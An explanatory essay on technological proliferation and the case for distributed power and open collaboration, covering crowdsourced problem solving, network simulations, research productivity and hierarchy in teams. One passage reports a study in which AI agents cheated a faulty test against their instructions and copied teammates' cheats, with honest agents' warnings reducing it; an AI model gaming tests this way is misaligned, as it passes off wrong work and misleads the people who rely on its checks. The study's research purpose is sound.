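# Distributed power, open collaboration and the risks of technological proliferation

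## What is the argument for distributed power and open collaboration?

Technological proliferation is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge needed to make it, to more people, groups and states. The term is most familiar from nuclear weapons. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) notes that the first atomic bomb had about a thousand times the destructive power of other weapons, and that the United States dropped it only six years after Albert Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. Only states have built such weapons since, because a bomb requires fissile material and large industrial facilities as well as knowledge. Much of the current worry is about technologies that can be made without such materials and facilities.

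Bray and Jonas, in *Democratization of Danger*, describe how individuals and small groups can now use drones, personal robots and gene-editing tools to do harm that once took the resources of a state. In *Getting Serious About Existential Risks*, the astronomer Martin Rees fears that a few people, "via error or terror", could start a breakdown of society too fast for governments to respond. Cheap techniques are part of the reason small groups have this power. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020), a speaker named Kosal discussed "frugal science", low-cost methods that work well enough outside a proper laboratory. Kosal wanted to support these methods where they help the broader population, but also to monitor them, because making a technical task inexpensive makes it easier for everyone, including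 people with bad intentions.

A dangerous tool causes a catastrophe only if someone uses it, by mistake or on purpose, a point Torres developed in *Agential Risks* (2016). Proliferation increases the number of people who could do so. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would use a mass-casualty weapon if able to. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about one in a thousand. If ten million have it, the expected number who would use it is ten, even though people are no more malicious than before.

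One response is to tighten control by watching people more closely, restricting knowledge or giving a central authority the power to stop dangerous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" lends support to this response. It holds that some future discovery may make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless governance becomes much stronger. Bray and Jonas consider a panicked swing towards centralised surveillance the most dangerous reaction. Chris William Callaghan, a management scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, makes the more ambitious proposal of spreading power widely and opening up research.

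### Callaghan's proposal

*Surviving a technological future* (Callaghan, 2018) reviews key threats from the proliferation of dangerous technologies and covers different sides of the debate. It concludes that openness in discovery is key to survival and that dispersed power is necessary for technological progress. The reasoning behind both conclusions is that many people working together solve problems faster than a few, and react sooner when somebody does something harmful.

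Open discovery means publishing research methods and findings for anyone to use. Power is dispersed, or distributed, when many actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a power asymmetry, a large difference between actors in their ability to decide, to obtain resources and information, or to coerce others. New technology changes these differences. *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey, 2007) analyses how artefacts and systems empower some agents and disempower others. A technology can therefore spread widely without spreading power evenly.

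Callaghan draws the mechanism from *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), a book on networked science by the physicist Michael Nielsen. Nielsen argues that expert attention is the scarce resource in research. A hard problem usually contains some step that would be easy for someone who would normally never hear about it. Online tools let a group show unfinished work to many people, who can each take on the part that suits their particular expertise and build on what others add. Nielsen adds that participants need a shared way of telling good contributions from bad ones, which mathematicians and programmers mostly have and people arguing about politics mostly lack.

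Power matters here because people need to be free to draw attention to problems, and fear can stop them from sharing information that others need. A junior researcher who fears a superior may keep quiet about a flaw in the superior's plan, and an official who fears punishment may withhold the first reports of an epidemic.

Still, a single clear counterexample would refute the claim of a "necessary condition", and the atomic bomb looks like one. The American government built it quickly, in great secrecy and under military command. A defender of Callaghan could reply that the physicists started from fission research that laboratories had published openly before the war, and that the claim is about progress over decades, not the completion of one project. That seems a fair reply, but it leaves a weaker and more plausible thesis, that concentrated power can complete a well-defined project while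 relying on ideas that it might be bad at producing.

### Probabilistic innovation

Callaghan worked out much of the case for large-scale collaboration in earlier papers, mostly about medicine, under the name "probabilistic innovation". *The probabilistic innovation theoretical framework* (Callaghan, 2017) cites a finding by Scannell and colleagues that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, falling about eighty-fold after inflation. Over the same period, the sciences that drug research relies on advanced enormously. Callaghan therefore reasons that the obstacle is how people organise research and share what they know.

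Incentives are part of the problem. Callaghan (2019), in *A new paradigm of knowledge management*, blames a market failure, in which companies seeking profit do not account for all the benefits their innovations bring to others, and an "academic failure", in which universities do not deliver the missing innovations either. Callaghan argues that the knowledge aggregation problem underlies both. Friedrich Hayek observed in 1945 that the knowledge a society needs is scattered among its members. Much of what experts know is also tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, so nobody can simply collect it in a database.

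Callaghan's remedy is to increase the number of problem solvers. If that number grows exponentially, the probability and speed of solving a problem can too. The goal is "real-time research", which Callaghan (2016), in *Knowledge Management and Problem Solving in Real Time*, describes as solving society's problems in "hours and days instead of years and decades". This speed would matter most when the necessary data appear only after an emergency has begun, as with a new virus. The same would be true of a deliberate attack with an engineered germ, which is why this theory about drug research is relevant to proliferation.

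The method in these papers is conceptual. Callaghan reasons by analogy from ant colonies, markets and flash mobs, so one has to go to elementary probability for a numerical version. Let N people work on a problem independently, each with the same small chance p of solving it within, say, a month. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 10 per cent among a hundred people and 63 per cent among a thousand. Among ten thousand, success is almost certain. As long as N times p is small, doubling the number of people nearly doubles the chance, so an exponentially growing crowd does bring exponentially growing odds, as Callaghan says. The growth then slows because a probability cannot exceed one.

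The formula also shows where the argument is weak. It requires p to be greater than zero, so *Contemporary HIV/AIDS research*, another of Callaghan's papers, confines the theory to problems that are "inherently 'solvable'", meaning that the answer realistically depends on how much attention people give them. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, each person's chance of finishing it in a month is zero, and a crowd of ten thousand does not help. The attempts must also be independent, because a thousand people who all try the same approach count for little more than one.

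Someone also has to sort the contributions, and there can be too many to handle. Callaghan calls this congestion and compares it to an airport that handles about a hundred aircraft a day suddenly having to land, and send off again, hundreds of thousands. Callaghan expects extra contributions to do more harm than good beyond some threshold, and concedes that groups may typically reach it too early for the method to work. Tacit knowledge makes the sorting even harder. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, can split work among large numbers of strangers because the tasks are short, fairly easy and independent of one another, but little serious research consists of such tasks.

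As proof of concept, Callaghan cites the Firefox browser, the Apache web server, Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies, and Foldit, a game in which players fold proteins. These projects establish that large groups of volunteers can produce things of value. They do not show how much the number of volunteers mattered, since nobody ran the same project with a tenth of the people. The result closest to a measurement comes from Retelny and colleagues, whom Callaghan discusses at length. Their software assembled "flash teams" of paid experts and passed work from one expert to the next. These teams produced design prototypes, courses and animations in half the working time of self-managed teams. The saving probably came more from good organisation than from the size of the crowd. In the 2017 paper, Callaghan acknowledges that the goal of real-time research is "as yet not attainable".

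In full open collaboration, outsiders can join the work on a problem and can see and use its intermediate results. InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' scientific problems online for outsiders to solve, meets only the first condition. It draws on a large crowd, but the firm that posted the problem keeps the solution, so the next solver cannot build on it. *Contemporary HIV/AIDS research* gives this as one reason why crowdsourced research has not matched the success of open-source software such as Linux.

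### Four separate claims

The case for distributed power and open collaboration contains four claims, and each could be true or false whatever happens to the others:

1. More solvers find answers faster. This is the scale effect, a rise in the speed or success of problem solving as more people take part.
2. Smaller power asymmetries bring in more solvers and better information.
3. Open networks respond sooner to harmful acts.
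4. These gains exceed the added misuse, where misuse is the deliberate use of a technology or finding to cause harm.

These claims need different evidence. Researchers could test the scale effect by giving the same problem to groups of different sizes. They could test the claim about power asymmetries by comparing steep and flat hierarchies, especially what people in them dare to report. They could test the claim about response by measuring the time between a harmful act and an effective countermeasure in open and closed settings. The claim that the gains exceed the misuse is the hardest to test, because it requires counting both the attacks that happened and those that did not.

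Power may also be hard to keep distributed when large numbers of people collaborate. In *Economies of Scale, Part III*, Fukuyama calls concentrated power, and the inequality that comes with it, the first and most obvious problem with scale. A platform that gathers a million solvers needs servers, rules and moderators, and whoever runs these gains power over the solvers.

Even if, as Callaghan hopes, more solvers find answers faster, flatter power relations bring them in, and open networks respond sooner, the world can still end up worse off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under secrecy there are two attacks in a decade and each kills 1,000 people, for a total of 2,000. Under openness, defenders find and deploy countermeasures sooner, so each attack kills only 500. But the published research also puts the weapon within reach of more groups, so there are six attacks, which kill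 3,000 people in total, 1,000 more than under secrecy. Openness reduces the total harm only if it cuts the harm per attack by a larger factor than it multiplies the number of attacks.

The condition is harder to meet when no response can undo the harm, because only the frequency of attacks matters, not the speed of the response. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models secret attempts to build a bomb, and its formula can be used here. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R). When R is 0.4, the probability is 33 per cent. If openness tripled R to 1.2, the probability would be 70 per cent.

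Open collaboration may also help attackers, because the scale effect applies to harmful inventions as well as useful ones. The economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population speeds up technological change because it contains more potential inventors, and that the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people use it. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, considers Kremer's theory as one possible explanation for how weapons developed. Once an invention has been published, one more user costs almost nothing, whether that user is a doctor or a poisoner. Much research produces dual-use knowledge of this kind, which can be used for both protection and attack. Attackers can also have an advantage in timing, because defenders who read a new finding may still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine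 and persuade people to take it, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

However, the fourth claim depends heavily on the word "added". If attackers would have discovered or bought the method anyway, publishing it adds little misuse and may give defenders time with the finding before attackers get it. Secrecy also has drawbacks, and Kosal told the National Academies workshop about knock-on effects of restricting access to certain technologies. Much also depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect against the attack. This balance probably differs between computer viruses and biological ones, so a single verdict on openness is unlikely to suit all technologies.

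### Open about what?

People who argue about openness often have different things in mind. A research group can be open about any of the following and closed about the rest:

- findings, such as the fact that a certain mutation makes a virus more contagious;
- methods, the steps by which the group found this out;
- materials, for instance virus samples, enriched uranium or the data on which engineers train an AI model;
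- tools, such as laboratory instruments, software or the trained model itself;
- intentions, meaning what the group plans to do next, and why.

How much openness adds to misuse depends heavily on what is open. The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models AI language models as quickly shortening design work, while the supply of material and the laws of physics still impose hard limits. A published design would therefore let few people without uranium build a weapon. Frugal science, by contrast, makes materials and tools cheap, so the published method may be the last thing an attacker lacks. Openness about intentions probably helps attackers least, though it can alert a rival to an idea worth stealing. It may also help most with early response, because neighbours who know what a laboratory is supposed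 to be doing can notice when it does something else.

These distinctions leave room for intermediate arrangements. For AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release as much as a rigorous risk assessment supports. The programmer Vitalik Buterin proposes "defensive acceleration", which would speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. This likewise assumes that people can tell in advance which knowledge is protective and which is dangerous.

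Openness and distributed power can also exist without each other, although Callaghan recommends them together. The drug industry has many large companies, none of which can dictate to the rest, so power among them is fairly well distributed, yet each guards its unfinished research as a trade secret. In AI, by contrast, anyone can download and alter an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), but only a few companies own enough computing power to train the largest ones. Meredith Whittaker (2026), in *Reframing Impact Open Source*, grants that open-source software arguably decentralised power, but objects that open-source AI benefits from that reputation while the industry's domination continues. Open Future's *The Paradox of Open* (2021), an essay by campaigners with almost twenty years in the open movement, argues that openness in the digital world can both challenge and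 enable concentrations of power. The company with the most computers may well benefit most from research that everybody is free to read. Evidence that publication speeds up discovery therefore does not show that power has spread, so each needs its own argument.

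## Do more problem solvers find answers faster?

The scale effect is easiest to see when people work on a problem separately and only one of them has to succeed. If n people work independently and each has probability p of finding the answer within a month, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, going from 1,000 solvers to 5,000 raises the chance of success from about 63 per cent to over 99 per cent, and adding more solvers after that barely changes it.

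Callaghan's claim is about speed as well as probability. If each solver has the same small chance of success on every day of work, the average wait for the first answer is roughly 1/(np) months, where n is the number of solvers and p is each one's chance of success in a month. If p is one in a thousand, the wait is a thousand months for one person, one month for a thousand people and six days for 5,000. The wait keeps shrinking as people join, even once success within the month is nearly certain, which is a good reason to want a very large group in an emergency. But it cannot fall below the time the quickest solver needs to do the work.

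Independence is probably the more doubtful assumption, since researchers in a field read the same journals and often try the same few approaches. If a thousand solvers have only 50 approaches among them, and everyone using a given approach succeeds or fails together, the group makes 50 independent attempts instead of a thousand. Its chance of success falls from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. Recruiting another 4,000 people who use the same 50 approaches would not raise it.

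A shared blind spot limits a group's chance of success, whatever its size. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone in a field believes something false that rules out the right answer. However many people from that field join the group, their chance of success cannot exceed 60 per cent. Once the group is large, one outsider who doubts the false belief may improve its chances more than another thousand insiders would.

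### Open contests at InnoCentive

Some of the best data on outside solvers come from InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' research problems online. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms in ten countries. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of them, in some cases for years. Each firm described its problem in two or three pages, set a deadline and offered a prize, which averaged just under $30,000. Outsiders solved 49 problems, or 29.5 per cent.

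That is a good result for problems that well-funded laboratories had failed to solve, but without a control group it is hard to say how good. The laboratories might have solved some of the problems themselves with the prize money and another few months. The firms also chose which problems to post, so they may have picked ones that suited outsiders.

Far fewer people worked on each problem than the size of the crowd suggests. InnoCentive had up to 80,000 registered scientists, of whom about 14,700 opened at least one detailed problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. The average problem had 240 readers and ten submissions. So the n in the formula is closer to ten than to 80,000, and the large crowd mainly made it more likely that a few suitable people would see the problem.

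*The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same contests, describes a pathology that a firm had seen in a drug study and that leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not explain. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally have come across a toxicology problem, solved it within weeks using methods common in their own field.

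The solved problems drew an average of 16.8 submissions and the unsolved ones 7.0. This difference alone does not show that more submissions make success more likely, because an easy problem will attract more submissions and is also more likely to be solved. When Lakhani and colleagues controlled for the prize, the time allowed and the kinds of people a problem attracted, the number of submissions no longer predicted success. The range of scientific interests among the solvers did predict it, with an increase of one standard deviation raising the probability of a solution by 39 per cent.

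The 166 contest problems drew about 1,640 submissions, of which 75, or 4.6 per cent, won prizes. If every submission had an independent 4.6 per cent chance of winning, the formula implies that ten submissions per problem would solve about 37 per cent of the problems. The contests solved only 29.5 per cent, as one would expect if nobody could solve some problems while others received several good answers. This is a rough check, because submissions were also spread unevenly across problems, which would lower the figure too.

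Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and found that winners tended to see the problem as further from their expertise than losers did. Women, who are more often outside the scientific establishment, were also more likely to win. Both results fit the idea that outsiders notice what a field's specialists miss, but the survey covered only 39 winners, seven of them women, and the effect of distance from one's expertise was small.

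Nearly three-quarters of the winners said they had built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Much of what the contests did, therefore, was apply existing knowledge to new problems. This is encouraging for responding quickly to a new threat, because adapting a known method usually takes less time than inventing one. There is less reason to expect a large crowd to quickly solve a problem for which nobody has a suitable method.

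### Does variety matter more than ability?

Part of the theory behind these contests comes from a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, solvers look for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver has a method that leads to improvements from some starting points and gets stuck at others. A team keeps going until none of its members can improve on the current solution. The theorem assumes that no single solver always reaches the best solution, and that somebody in the population can improve any solution that falls short of the best. Under these and some technical assumptions, a large enough team picked at random does better than an equally large team of the individually best solvers, provided that the best solvers are chosen from a large enough pool.

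For example, a problem might have ten starting points. Method A reaches the best solution from eight of them and method B from only five, but those five include the two where A fails. In a large pool, many people use method A, so a team of the top performers consists entirely of them and fails from two starting points. A team that uses both methods succeeds from all ten, although its average member is worse.

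The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The random team succeeds because the model guarantees that a helpful person exists and makes the team large enough to include them, while the expert team fails because its members are identical. Thompson also argued that random selection, rather than diversity itself, explained the results of Hong and Page's computer simulations. In a 2019 reply, the philosopher Daniel Singer defended diversity as the explanation and argued that people need to be clearer about how they measure it. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the type of problem in the model and found that the result depends on it. Experts do better when similar solutions tend to be about equally good, because skill then carries over from one problem to the next.

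Thompson seems right that the theorem gives no reason to think a real group includes someone who can take the next step. Whether it does depends on the problem and on who turns up. But in the model, a second copy of the best expert adds nothing, which agrees with the finding that varied interests predicted success at InnoCentive and the number of submissions did not. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews research on groups and similarly reports that they tend to do worse when their members are highly correlated, and that how members interact matters more than their individual skill.

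For Callaghan's proposal, this means that who joins a project matters at least as much as how many people join. An open invitation can attract people the organisers would never have thought to ask, but it can also attract thousands who all have the same training.

### Can people share too much?

InnoCentive's solvers could not see each other's attempts, so the contests are evidence about many people searching in parallel. Open collaboration should have a further advantage, because people can build on each other's partial answers. A well-known example is the Polymath project, which began in 2009 when the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable lines in high-dimensional versions of noughts and crosses. Participants posted unfinished ideas as comments on a blog. After about six weeks and some 800 substantive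 comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

This was quick for a problem of that difficulty, though nobody knows how long Gowers would have needed with two or three colleagues. Only 27 people did the work, although anyone with an internet connection could have joined. Polymath is good evidence that strangers can do serious mathematics together in public, but much weaker evidence that a thousand people would have done it faster.

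Sharing also has a drawback, because people who can see each other's work stop making independent attempts. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members could copy a better solution from a neighbour or look for an improvement themselves. Closely connected groups did better at first but worse in the long run. Their members soon all copied the same fairly good solution, and few kept exploring even when a better one existed.

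In web-based experiments published in 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search for the best spot in a hidden landscape. Participants could see how their neighbours in a network were doing. Networks that spread information quickly did better than networks that spread it slowly, even on a landscape that earlier theory had suggested would favour the slow ones. But Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported in 2016 that partly connected groups developed complex solutions that fully connected groups of the same size never reached.

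Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Mason and Watts's participants needed to find one good spot, so hearing about it quickly helped. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the most complex solutions combined discoveries from different lines of work. A fully connected group copied its most successful member early on and abandoned the other lines, so it had nothing left to combine.

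How much weight people give to each other's results matters, as does who can see them. Rodriguez-Sickert, Cosmelli and colleagues (2015), in *The Underlying Social Dynamics of Paradigm Shifts*, simulated a research community on a landscape with two hills. Everyone starts on the lower hill, which stands for the accepted theory, and has to cross a valley to reach the higher one. Each researcher climbs, takes occasional random steps, and moves towards higher colleagues and away from lower ones. A parameter α sets how much the researcher relies on colleagues, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

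With a small α, the community reached the higher hill sooner than with an α of zero. Pioneers could still wander off, and once a few had crossed the valley, they pulled the rest after them. Above an α of about 0.4, the community took longer than if its members had ignored each other, because the majority on the old hill kept pulling potential pioneers back. The exact threshold depends on the numbers that the researchers put into the model. In simulations with groups of 12, 24 and 36, the larger groups took longer to move when α was high, which is the opposite of a simple scale effect.

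A group can also spread a bad method. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

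In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see in a shared record of their team's work that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated. Labelling a cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

The experiment most relevant to open collaboration used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating spread further when the links were random (34 per cent) than when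 neighbours were mostly linked to each other (26 per cent), but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

Openness also helped reduce cheating. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An agent that sees its neighbours' code but not their objections is therefore exposed to the cheating without the warnings that reduce it.

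These figures may not hold in other settings. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments in which Vaid tested it. None of the network agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The faulty test also mattered a great deal, because it rewarded the wrong answer. Nielsen's condition that collaborators need a shared way to tell good contributions from bad ones applies here. Copying spreads the solutions that the test rewards, so when the test is faulty, more connections give wrong answers more ways to spread.

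### The scale effect in a whole economy

Economists have asked the same question about entire countries over decades. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of the industrialised countries. The alternative that Jones developed uses an idea production function of the form

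new ideas per year = δL^λA^φ.

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. The constant δ sets the overall rate of discovery.

The exponent λ measures how the output of ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Jones expects it to be lower because people duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the output of ideas by only 41 per cent.

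The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Earlier knowledge can make research easier, as when a new microscope opens up a field, and economists call this standing on shoulders. It can also make research harder, because people tend to find the easy things first, and economists call this fishing out. φ is the net result of these two effects, and it is negative if fishing out is stronger.

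Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δL^λ/A^(1−φ). If φ is less than 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. The number of researchers has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper estimates that total American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

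Returns fell faster in some fields than in others. Bloom and colleagues divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor density grew by 35 per cent, a ratio of 0.2. For the whole economy the ratio was above 3. Each advance in chips therefore made the next only slightly harder, and research productivity fell quickly mainly because so many researchers joined the effort. Two kinds of cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before their productivity declined.

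In *The 'death of innovation' paradox, R&D and the scientific potential of crowdsourcing*, Callaghan (2019) presents crowdsourcing as a way out of this decline. The paper builds on Martin Weitzman's theory that new ideas come from combining old ones, and argues that open research can achieve the scale effects that conventional research lacks. The argument is conceptual, but the InnoCentive contests give it some support, because many winners adapted existing solutions to new fields. The contests cannot show whether returns would hold up if everybody worked this way for decades.

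The long-run decline is also less relevant to emergencies than it might seem. The stock of knowledge hardly changes in a few weeks, so λ matters much more than φ in an outbreak. Doubling the number of virologists will save little time if they mostly duplicate each other's work, but it could save a lot if they divide the work well, even if virology now yields less per researcher than it did fifty years ago.

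### Is finding ideas the bottleneck?

Some economists dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, partly because they disagree about what counts as steady progress. If a field yields 100 units of grain and constant research effort adds 1.5 units a year, the yield grows by 1.5 per cent at first, but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 150 units. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity. Others disagree, according to an essay in an OECD book, because constant effort still produced constant absolute gains. The absolute measure may be more natural for someone who wants to know how soon a specific problem will be solved.

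Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, raise a more basic objection. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for.

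Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a firm can file more of them for smaller inventions. But if that were the whole explanation, each patent should contribute less to growth over time, and Fort and colleagues did not find this. Their results suggest that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the finding to the hope that AI will supply a vast number of researchers. These researchers would meet the need if low output per researcher were the main constraint on growth, but they might help far less if the constraint is elsewhere.

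The same holds for a single problem. A treatment might need ten months of searching for a suitable molecule and twenty months of testing. If a crowd cut the search to one day, the total would fall from thirty months to just over twenty. Adding more solvers would then save at most another day, unless some of them could help with the testing. A crowd may even slow the work if it sends the testers more candidates than they can handle. Software projects have a similar problem with backlogs of reported but unrepaired flaws.

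Fewer people seem to contribute when a problem requires laboratory work. On InnoCentive, firms wanted experimental proof for 58 per cent of the problems and only a written theory for the rest. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people who had opened a problem were less likely to submit anything if it required experimental proof. People can theorise about an enzyme at home, but they need equipment to test it. This seems to limit the scale effect seriously in biology and medicine, where Callaghan most wants to use it, but much less in mathematics.

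### Larger populations and better weapons

Kremer's argument that a larger population contains more potential inventors applies equally to crossbows and ploughs. Bentley and O'Brien (2012) point out in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* that a larger population also gives each solution more chances to be copied.

*Rise of the war machines* tests this idea on almost 10,000 years of history. The starting point is a model by Kremer and others in which technology grows at the rate

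dT/dt = kNT,

where T is the level of technology, N is the population of the world and k is a constant. This is the idea production function with both exponents set to 1 and the whole of humanity as the research staff. The data cover 373 states and smaller societies in 35 regions. For each century, the researchers recorded which of 46 military technologies a society used, combined these into an index, and looked for conditions that predicted the index a century later.

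World population, the spread of iron and cavalry, and a region's closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade network that linked the two ends of Eurasia, were all strong predictors of military technology. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference. The Arabian Peninsula, for example, adopted much of the military technology of the rest of Eurasia around 300 CE, when its societies were still fairly small but were becoming more involved in Silk Route trade. A society's military technology seems to have depended more on which other societies it was in contact with than on its own resources.

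These results do not prove that population and contact caused the change. Many other things rose along with world population over the same millennia, and *Rise of the war machines* acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could be responsible. The index records when societies adopted a technology, whether they invented it or copied it, so it combines the scale effect with proliferation. It also covers only pre-industrial societies, so it may be a poor guide to weapons developed in modern research laboratories.

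Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if the scale effect applies regardless of what people invent. Population and contact probably helped defenders as well, since the index includes armour and fortifications. For instance, soldiers adopted chain mail, scale armour and plate as bows and crossbows became better at piercing armour. The index adds attack and defence together, so it cannot show which gained more from a larger and better connected world.

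## Do large differences in power slow problem solving?

A large difference in power can slow a group down because subordinates withhold bad news, or because leaders shut out capable people or block useful changes that threaten their own position.

Bad news is most likely to get lost when it has to pass through several people who each have something to fear. Suppose an embarrassing finding has to go through five levels of management, and the manager at each level has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on. It then reaches the top only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This can happen without anyone lying, and the people at the top may not know that anything is missing.

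Germany shut people out of research in 1933, when the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish scholars and political opponents from university posts. The economist Fritz Waldinger found that about 18 per cent of mathematics professors lost their positions, and that doctoral students in the departments that lost good professors did worse afterwards. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger later estimated that American inventors increased their patenting by 31 per cent in the chemical fields where émigrés from Germany worked. This is fairly strong evidence, because the government did not choose its victims by how promising their research was. But it shows the harm done by losing experts, which a dictator who expelled nobody would have avoided.

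Leaders may also resist change to protect themselves. Emperor Francis I of Austria opposed railways because he feared they would bring revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2006 that rulers block new technology mainly when they face limited competition but still fear losing power. Rulers who face strong competition have strong reason to keep up, while very secure rulers have little to fear from change. If this is right, spreading power a little could increase obstruction before spreading it further reduces it.

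### Leaders who feel powerful

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, tested whether leaders who feel powerful silence people with useful information. In one experiment, 106 students in 20 teams tried to climb a simulated Mount Everest. Members had different information about matters such as the weather, supplies and health, so a team could plan well only if they shared it. The day before, some of the leaders had written a few sentences about a time they had power over someone. According to their teammates, these leaders did about 33 per cent of the talking, compared with 19 per cent for the other leaders. Their teams achieved 59 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams.

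In another experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a fictional murder. Everyone had the same 45 clues, but eight more clues each went to only one member. A team was unlikely to find the murderer without combining these eight. One member of each team wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries. In half of the teams, this person also wore a name tag with the word "leader". Of the teams with name tags, three of the 12 whose leader had written about power found the murderer, compared with nine of the 12 whose leader had written about groceries. Of the 24 teams without name tags, 14 found the murderer, and the writing topic made little difference.

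Teams whose leaders had written about groceries did at least as well as teams without a leader, so having a leader was not in itself harmful. Teams did worse when the leader felt powerful and the others deferred to the title. This may be easy to prevent. In a third experiment, 38 teams chose a finance director. Leaders who had written about power did 35 per cent of the talking, but 28 per cent when they read in their instructions that everyone had something unique to contribute.

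One serious reason for caution about these results is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Gino denies wrongdoing, and this paper is not among the four that the blog Data Colada made accusations about. But Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators reported who had handled the data in their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all three experiments. The experiments also used few teams, so the results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

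### Hierarchy across thousands of teams

A much larger body of evidence suggests that hierarchy harms teams very slightly on average. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. Hierarchy had a correlation of −0.08 with performance and −0.11 with viability, which is roughly a team's capacity to keep working together.

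A correlation of −0.08 means that hierarchy accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance, so knowing how hierarchical a team is hardly helps to predict how well it will do. If hierarchy and performance both follow a bell curve, about 47 per cent of the more hierarchical half of teams would perform above the median, compared with 53 per cent of the flatter half.

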